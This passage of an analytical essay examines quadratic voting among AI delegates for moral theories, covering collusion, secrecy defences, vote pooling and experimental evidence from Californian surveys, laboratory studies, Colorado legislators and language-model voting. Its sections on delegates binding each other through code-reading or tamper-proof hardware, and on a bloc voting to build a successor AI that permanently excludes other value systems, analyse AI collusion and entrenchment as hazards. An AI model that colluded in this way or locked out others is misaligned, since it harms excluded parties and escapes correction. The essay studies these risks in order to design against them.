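The usual defence is to prevent voters from proving how they voted. In the library and bus route example, suppose one delegate keeps the bargain and the other secretly spends all 100 credits on its own cause. The cheat's cause gets 17.1 votes and its partner's gets 7.1. If both cheat, each cause gets 10 votes, which is still more than the 7.1 a delegate's cause gets if only its partner cheats. The delegates are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would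 do better if both kept the bargain.

Quadratic voting requires more secrecy than ordinary voting. Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, argue that organisers must hide how many votes each person cast as well as which side they were on, and mustn't publish even an anonymous list of the amounts spent. Otherwise a vote buyer could ask two people who already agree with him to spend exactly $42.13 each. If one vote costs one cent, they would cast about 130 votes between them for $84.26, while the buyer would pay $168.52 to cast that many himself. Hardly anyone else would spend exactly $42.13, so he could check the list to see whether they had obeyed.

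Park and Rivest's simplest design uses wax. A voter pays cash equal to the square of the number of votes they want, receives a block of wax whose weight matches that number, and drops it into one of two opaque containers. Officials melt the wax before opening the containers, so they learn the total weight for each side but not the size of any block. Park and Rivest say they don't solve collusion. Secrecy makes a deal harder to enforce, but people can still keep one voluntarily.

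Their standard of secrecy still lets people learn whatever they can work out from the published totals. In a large election they can learn almost nothing about individual votes this way, but with three delegates they may be able to work out how each one voted. If Welfare knows that it cast 4 votes for the programme, that Liberty cast 1 against and that the total was +3, then Nature must have kept its promise to abstain.

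Announcing only which proposals pass would help prevent collusion. If the programme and the repeal both fail, Welfare can't tell whether Nature cheated or Liberty found out about the deal and moved its votes. But if the programme passes, that would still reassure Welfare that the deal had held.

### Delegates that can predict or bind each other

A secret ballot hides how someone voted, so it does little against voters who can show in advance how they will vote. People often keep promises that nobody can check, and many cooperate in experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. Software agents might be able to do more than make promises. If two agents can read each other's code, each can follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate". Two copies of such a program, which researchers call FairBot, do cooperate, and neither needs to see the other's ballot afterwards.

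Agents that can't read each other's code could commit in other ways. A delegate might put the key that controls its vote inside tamper-proof hardware programmed to cast the agreed ballot. Cryptographic voting systems can let a voter secretly replace a key after selling it, but this protection fails if the hardware blocks the replacement. Companies that share an agent could sign a contract with penalties if outcomes suggest that someone cheated.

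Delegates could in principle use the same abilities against collusion, by all committing to vote without side deals. But this works only if every delegate commits, whereas a side deal needs only two. A group of three might manage to agree. They would still have to define side deals in a way that covers two delegates that never communicate but correctly predict that each will help the other.

A person weighing moral theories can avoid both collusion and tactical voting by filling in each theory's ballot sincerely. Collusion is therefore mainly a problem for companies, states or AIs that share an agent and cast their own votes.

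### Discounts and automatic pooling

Another defence is to count a group of colluders as a single voter. Suppose n delegates with B credits each pool their votes on n issues. If the organisers treat them as one delegate with n × B credits, that delegate can spend B credits on each issue and cast √B votes there. Each member could have cast the same number on its own issue without a deal, so the group gains nothing from pooling.

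The group is hard to identify. Proofs that discounts of this kind resist collusion in quadratic funding assume accurate information about who belongs to which group. Inferring groups from similar votes, as Gitcoin's later rule does with donations, can penalise the wrong delegates. One measure of similarity between two ballots is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The colluding ballots of Welfare and Nature score 0.22, while the sincere ballots of Liberty and Nature score 0.35. A discount for similarity would therefore penalise two delegates that had made no deal more than two that had.

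Alternatively, the counting program could automate collusion for everyone. After the vote, it would pair up delegates, add each pair's ballots together, and give both delegates the result, scaled up to use their full budgets. If everyone already got the benefits of collusion, private deals might seem pointless.

But delegates can exploit the pairing. Suppose one delegate puts 9 votes on a library, and its partner cares only about a pond. If the partner honestly puts 9 votes on the pond, pooling gives each project about 12.7 votes. If it instead casts 1 vote for the pond and 8.94 votes against the library, the library votes almost cancel out. The combined ballot is then almost entirely for the pond, and enlarging it gives the pond about 18 votes and the library about 1. The partner has directed almost all of the first delegate's credits to the pond by pretending to oppose a library it doesn't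 care about.

The program could pool votes only on issues where both partners already vote the same way. This would prevent the trick but exclude deals like the one between Welfare and Nature, who voted on opposite sides of the programme. Pooling all the ballots at once is no better, because every delegate would end up with the same ballot, in proportion to the original totals, and the same proposals would pass as if nobody had pooled. Delegates that had colluded before the vote would keep their advantage.

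### Collusion or coalition-building

Some people object that this treats ordinary politics as cheating. Groups with different causes have long agreed to support each other. American trade unions such as the Teamsters backed the civil rights movement in the 1960s, and few people would call that a conspiracy. If a voting rule rewards people for finding allies, perhaps that counts in its favour.

This objection is partly right. When allies persuade each other to care about new causes, their stakes change, and their ballots should change too. But swapping votes changes nobody's stakes, so the ballots then measure both how much each delegate cares and how good it is at finding and trusting partners. Suppose three systems with the same budget each have one favourite proposal, and two of them agree to swap votes. Each of their proposals gets 41% more votes than the third system's, though they have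 no better claim to the extra votes. The third may have been left out only because it was harder to understand or slower to find an ally.

Vote trading is also less useful under quadratic voting, because a credit budget already lets delegates shift votes from issues that matter little to them to issues that matter more. Further trades can therefore distort the result instead of correcting it.

Whether collusion defeats the scheme depends on what would have happened without it. The deal between Welfare and Nature makes the result worse by the standard of equal budgets, because the sum of the three payoffs falls from 19 to 16. But suppose all three delegates would otherwise have voted tactically and passed only the reserve, for a sum of 13. If Welfare and Liberty agree to put all nine of their votes each on their favourite proposals, and Nature responds by saving the reserve, all three proposals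 pass and the sum returns to 19. This deal doesn't need enforcing, since none of the three could gain by changing its ballot alone. Nature still loses 5, so a deal can hurt outsiders even when it restores the result of sincere voting.

Other deals help everyone. In the legislature where all 100 members preferred two experienced candidates but voted for newcomers, nobody could gain by switching alone. If nine of the leading newcomer's supporters agreed to put all their credits on one of the experienced candidates, that candidate would win by about 64 votes to 55, a result the 91 members outside the deal would also prefer. A coalition like this solves a problem of expectations. Sharing votes so that each takes fewer credits doesn't help outsiders this way, because the extra votes matter only where they overcome somebody's opposition.

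It is also unclear whether quadratic voting is more vulnerable to collusion than the alternatives. The blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argued that it is. According to the post, a group that can coordinate under ordinary voting has a stronger motive to turn out and become informed, but this advantage levels off once its members are sure to vote and know which way. Under quadratic voting, the group also has a motive to buy more votes, and this motive grows with the group's size. An addition to the post withdraws the claim that the advantage levels off under ordinary voting.

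In small parliaments, quadratic voting seems to resist collusion slightly better than majority rule. Under majority rule, two allied delegates out of three win every vote, however long the agenda. Under quadratic voting with 81 credits each, two allies that spread their credits evenly over k proposals cast a combined 18/√k votes on each. With more than four proposals, this is less than the 9 votes the third delegate can cast by spending all its credits on one. The third delegate can then win the proposal it cares about most, unless the allies guess which it is and defend it.

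### Building a successor without the others

The most dangerous deal is one that the losers can never reverse, such as a vote to build a successor AI that leaves out some value systems. A participant in the forum thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* observes that this is almost the same as forming a permanent majority bloc. The bloc's members don't have to trust each other to keep voting together, because the successor keeps the other value systems excluded.

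Suppose every future agenda looks like the running example and all delegates vote sincerely. The table shows the payoffs from each agenda if one system is left out of the successor and the other two keep equal budgets.

| Systems in the successor | What passes | Welfare | Liberty | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | All three proposals | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Welfare and Liberty | All three proposals | 5 | 11 | 3 |
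| Welfare and Nature | Programme and reserve | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Liberty and Nature | Repeal and reserve | −3 | 12 | 7 |

Nature gains from joining either of the others, and gains most with Liberty. If the two propose a successor without Welfare, Liberty gains 1 per agenda, Nature gains 4 and Welfare loses 8. Voting that reflected these stakes would reject the proposal. But a successor would decide every later agenda, so each system has far more at stake in this vote than in any other, and each delegate spends its whole budget on it. Each therefore casts 9 votes, even though Welfare stands to lose 8 per agenda and Liberty to gain only 1. With equal budgets, quadratic voting has become majority rule on the decision where intensity matters most, and the proposal passes by 18 votes to 9.

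Buying votes with money would have protected Welfare better, if all three systems had equal wealth and their stakes were comparable, because Liberty would not have paid much for so small a gain. Larger credit budgets would not help, since everyone's would grow. Requiring more than two-thirds of the votes cast to exclude a system would block this proposal, which has exactly two-thirds, but a system with less than a third of the total credence could still be excluded.

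The parliament could instead require a system's consent before adopting a successor that excludes it. The workshop participant who raised the problem considered a special rule for successors, but thought it would be hard to define one without loopholes. A bloc might hand important work to a separate program without calling it a successor, or gradually reduce the other systems' budgets.

Another contributor to the same thread suggested that the delegates could agree, before knowing which such proposals would come up, never to vote for them. Each would give up the chance to exclude others in return for not being excluded. The contributor also saw why some might refuse. If each of the three possible pairs were equally likely to seize control, Welfare would expect an average of about 3.7 per agenda and Liberty 8.7. Both get more than that from the full parliament, so they would agree. Nature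 would expect 4.7, compared with 3 from the full parliament, so it would refuse.

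## What votes by people show about credit budgets

The dangers of tactical voting and collusion are predictions about what well-informed delegates would do. Researchers have also given vote budgets to real people, who know and calculate less, and recorded their votes.

### Four Californian initiatives

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked each person to vote on four initiatives being prepared for the November ballot and to divide 100 points among the four by importance. The initiatives concerned bilingual teaching, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Half the respondents then used storable votes, which here meant one ordinary vote on each initiative plus a single bonus vote. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting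 (QV). After data cleaning, the two samples had 306 and 313 people.

The simplified ballot let respondents vote without doing the arithmetic. They could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or one worth 2, with at most one vote on any initiative. These weights are close to those under the true quadratic rule, where spreading four credits evenly over four, three, two or one initiatives makes each vote worth 1, 1.15, 1.41 or 2. But all the votes on a ballot had the same weight, so a person who cared twice as much about immigration as about tenure had to treat the two as equal or leave tenure out.

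To measure welfare, Casella and Sanchez added up the importance points of everyone on the winning side of each initiative. They scored each voting rule by what they call its share of the surplus, where 0% is the welfare coin flips would produce on average and 100% is the welfare if the side with more points always won.

In the original samples, both budget rules gave the same four results as majority rule. Only the immigration initiative was close. In the QV sample it failed by 136 to 130 on a head count and by 124.6 to 124.4 under QV. Since each sample amounts to a single election, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each by picking respondents at random, with repeats allowed. They ran the votes under several assumptions about behaviour, from what respondents actually did to what theory recommends. They also merged the samples so that both rules could be compared on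 the same electorate. The table gives averages across these assumptions.

| | Storable votes, own sample | QV, own sample | Storable votes, merged | QV, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations where a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% | 18% | 34% |
| Of these, simulations with a welfare loss | 11% | 31% | 14% | 13% |
| Share of the surplus | 85% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Share of the surplus under majority rule | 71% | 94% | 89% | 89% |

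In the working-paper version, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2019) concluded that QV produced more minority victories and higher average welfare than storable votes, but also more inefficient minority victories. The merged samples clearly support the conclusion that QV produced more minority victories. They don't support the conclusion that it produced more inefficient ones, since losses were about equally common under the two rules. QV's rate of losses was high in its own sample probably partly because majority rule did so well there that minority victories could improve little. Welfare was higher under QV, but none of the differences in surplus was statistically significant.

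Respondents also concentrated their votes too much. In theory, 24% of them should have chosen the single heavy vote, given the importance points they had reported, but 40% did. QV did better in these data when Casella and Sanchez added an ordinary vote on every initiative.

Even ideal ballots could fall short on this measure of welfare. Suppose one voter puts all 100 points on passing an initiative, while three opponents each put 25 points on defeating it and 25 on each of three other initiatives. The supporter's best ballot is one vote worth 2, and each opponent's is four votes worth 1. The initiative fails by 3 to 2, although its supporter has 100 points at stake and its opponents have 75 in total. This happens because the measure gives all voters the same total points, whereas a quadratic budget equalizes the sum of their squared votes. Both are chosen rules for comparing voters, and the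 experiment can't show which is right.

### Small groups in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty by paying people according to the outcome. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested 182 students in groups of two, three and six. Each group made two or three yes-or-no decisions in a row. A computer showed each student how much the current decision was worth to them, from 1 to 100 points for or against, and students earned those points if the vote went their way. Each student had one ordinary vote per decision and as many bonus votes as there were decisions.

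Across the 13 sessions, predicted efficiency accounted for 97.5% of the variation in actual efficiency, even though most students did not play the predicted strategies. In pairs facing two decisions, the best plan is to put both bonus votes on the first decision if it is worth more than 50 points, and otherwise to save both for the second. Most students instead increased their votes from one to two to three as the first decision's value rose.

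The students' rule of thumb resembles one that would have gained pairs more than the equilibrium. If both members cast one vote for values below 33, two for values up to 66 and three above that, they can expect 44% of the surplus, compared with 37% in equilibrium, where each plays the best individual strategy. A member calculating their own advantage would abandon this rule, so two highly capable delegates might do worse than two students.

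The effect of storable votes depended on group size. Compared with one vote per decision, they improved results by an average of 38% in pairs and 4% in groups of six, but made them 3% worse in groups of three. The theory had predicted a loss for groups of three. Three people with one vote each never tie, so majority rule already does well. Storable votes can also leave one member with three votes for the last decision when the other two have one each, and that member then wins even if they care little about it. Three delegates who voted with credits on one proposal after another would face the same problem, which a single ballot covering every proposal would avoid.

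Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, tested quadratic pricing itself, but with money. Their 250 subjects in Zürich formed ten groups of three and twenty of eleven, and each group repeatedly chose between two options. In every round, each subject was equally likely to favour either option, and the strength of that preference was 10 with 75% probability or 70 with 25%. Under bidding, subjects could buy up to ten votes at a quadratic price, and each received the average of the others' payments as a rebate. After 20 rounds of both bidding and ordinary voting, each group chose one of the two methods for 20 more rounds.

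Groups of three that chose bidding reached 93% efficiency, compared with the 79% that majority rule would have achieved with the same values. Groups of eleven reached 85% or 89%, depending on the price of votes, compared with 71% under majority rule. Bidding achieved these gains even though subjects' votes understated the differences between their values. In groups of three, theory predicted that a subject with a value of 10 would cast one vote and a subject with a value of 70 would cast five, but the averages were 1.61 and 4.39. At those averages, one subject with a value of 70 would still outvote two with a value of 10, by 4.39 to 3.22.

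Eighteen of the twenty large groups chose to keep bidding, but only four of the ten small ones did. Some subjects complained that others could bid nothing and let the rest pay, which is more obvious in a group of three. Credits with no other use would remove that complaint, but they would also remove the benefit in this experiment, because people can't use such credits to show how much they care when there is only one decision.

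### Surveys with credits

Most evidence about quadratic credit budgets comes from opinion surveys, where the vote totals don't decide anything. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) asked registered American voters about ten policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and gun background checks. They randomly assigned respondents to a seven-point rating scale (1,095 people), to quadratic voting (QV) with 100 credits (1,048), or to the scale followed by QV (1,055).

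People voting with credits went back and changed their answers on 35% of the policies, compared with 8% for people who used only the rating scale, and they took about 30 seconds longer. The share of respondents who took a strong position on at least eight of the ten policies fell from 13% on the scale to 7% under QV. Quarfoot and colleagues defined a strong position under QV as three votes or more. The budget was just large enough for three votes on all ten policies, which take 90 credits, but not for four votes on each, which would take 160.

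People also gave fewer extreme answers under QV, so opinions looked less polarised. Quarfoot and colleagues suggest that how divided a country seems depends partly on how pollsters ask. That is plausible, but the budget prevents anyone from giving extreme answers on every issue, so the drop in extreme answers is weak evidence that people are less divided than they say.

Quarfoot and colleagues then asked respondents which issues they would like more information about, so that they could act on them. Of the people who gave a policy the strongest support on the rating scale, 42% requested information. Strong supporters under QV requested it at almost the same overall rate, but those who had cast four or more votes did so more often than those who had cast three. The rating scale could not show this difference because it put all of the strongest supporters in one category.

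Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, ran a more demanding test of this with 3,551 Americans. They compared QV with a rating scale, both alone and combined with a question about how important each issue was to the respondent. Respondents could then promise part of any $100 lottery prize they won to groups campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and penalise a fellow respondent for political donations.

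QV votes predicted donations better than answers on the plain scale did. On the later tasks, the difference in behaviour between people who gave the lowest and highest answers was at least twice as large under QV as on the plain scale. Adding the importance question to the scale increased that difference by at most half. The later sample was too small to establish that QV was better than the scale with the importance question. QV answers contained more useful information but also more random error. Cavaillé and colleagues suspect that 100 credits were too few for some people and too many for others.

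Leftover credits may have caused some of that error. In the earlier survey, surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue. Quarfoot and colleagues suggest that respondents used spare credits to cast single votes on policies they had meant to leave blank. A delegate with no other use for its credits might do the same. A stray vote could decide a close proposal in a parliament of three, though it would hardly matter among a thousand voters.

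These surveys can't show whether the limited budget or the quadratic price causes the difference from rating scales. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), a research group, tested each without the other. In preliminary results, neither a budget with a flat price nor a quadratic price without a budget differed significantly from a rating scale. The group concluded that both are necessary. That fits the theory, but the preliminary experiment may have missed a real difference.

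### Spending bills in Colorado

The best-known official use of quadratic voting began in 2019 with the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that by April, more than 100 bills costing over $120 million in total were competing for $40 million. Rogers noted in *WIRED* that each of the 41 House Democrats had probably sponsored at least one of the bills, so an ordinary vote would mostly reveal self-interest.

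The year before, each member had cast 15 votes for 15 different bills. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* quotes Representative Chris Hansen calling the result a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. With 100 credits each under quadratic voting, the members produced a clear ranking. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* adds that weeks of discussion had not settled the matter, and that party leaders used the ranking as a guide to what the group supported.

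RadicalxChange helped to run the vote and promotes the method, so its account is not a neutral evaluation. A clear ranking helps leaders choose, but it could still misrepresent what members cared about. Checking this would require a separate record of members' priorities, like the importance points in the Californian study.

The practice spread to Senate Democrats. Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023) reported that a conservative think tank planned to challenge it. According to Goodland, in *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*, a Denver court ruled the system illegal in January 2024, and the Democrats replaced it. RadicalxChange has also run a small spending vote in Harlem, and its *Quadratic Voting in New York City* calls the method secure and practical for local government. *Does QVSR Improve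 Policy RLE* describes a pilot that uses quadratic surveys to inform policymakers and aims to examine whether the method leads to better decisions.

### Language models with points to spend

Recent systems let language models vote with budgets, but the votes are about which answer is correct. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), several models propose answers and score one another's from a budget of 100 points each. Each model adds to an answer's score the square root of the points it gives that answer, divided by 10. Giving all 100 points to one answer adds 1 to its score, while giving 25 points to each of four answers adds 0.5 to each. *MALLM* (2025), a framework for experiments with groups of models, includes a rule that has each model divide 10 points among the proposed answers, with every point counting equally.

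In both cases the points express confidence. The models are all supposed to look for the best answer, so none has interests of its own to defend. *AgentCity* (2026) points out that an earlier study of ranked ballots among language models tested only sincere agents, not strategic ones or hostile blocs. *AgentCity*'s own design allows for adversarial agents but also uses ranked ballots. No published experiment appears to have given language models conflicting goals and a quadratic budget.

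### From people to value systems

The best-supported finding is that people with a limited budget spend more of it on what matters more to them, and that rough ballots are often good enough. This adds little for a delegate that already knows its value system's stakes, since it can calculate the right proportions. It may matter more to a person filling in a ballot on a theory's behalf. Someone asked how strongly a Kantian would object to each of ten practices might answer "very strongly" ten times, much as people do on rating scales. A budget would force them to think about which objections are strongest, though nobody seems to have tried this.

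People erred in opposite directions when they spent vote budgets, so their mistakes don't provide a general correction for these ballots. Subjects in Zürich spread their influence too evenly between high and low stakes, while respondents in California concentrated theirs too much. The direction of the error may depend on the design of the ballot, since the settings differ in many ways, including the use of money in one and ready-made classes of votes in the other.

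The evidence is weakest on the most serious dangers for a small parliament. In the storable-votes experiments, students saw how many votes the others had spent but never learned how much the others valued each decision. They sat in separate booths, and the computer put them in new groups after every two or three decisions, so they had little chance to make or keep deals. In the Californian study, each person was one of about 300. Good results under these conditions are weak evidence that vote budgets would work for three delegates who know one another's stakes or can bind themselves to a deal.

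Colorado's legislators came closer, because they knew one another and had their own bills to trade over. But 41 of them took part in the first vote, and party leaders could have overridden a ranking that looked manipulated.

The researchers also controlled the agenda, and nobody could add a decoy, divide a proposal or turn one voter into several. Cavaillé and colleagues say that the effect of changing the list of issues still needs to be studied. The experiments also included nobody like a delegate for an absolute prohibition, since every outcome in the laboratory had a finite value.

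None of these methods can show whether equal budgets treat value systems fairly. Laboratory experimenters could call a result efficient because they had assigned every subject's stakes in the same currency. Cavaillé and colleagues could compare votes with donations because giving up a dollar is a sacrifice for every respondent, even if not an equal one. A moral theory has no money to give up and no behaviour of its own to compare with its votes.

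An experiment could still match the three-delegate case much more closely. Researchers could pay three participants according to the stakes of Welfare, Liberty and Nature, show each of them the others' payoffs, and let them sign binding agreements before they vote. They could then repeat the experiment with language models in the three roles. The results would show how often such delegates pass all three proposals, as sincere voting does, and how often only the land reserve passes.
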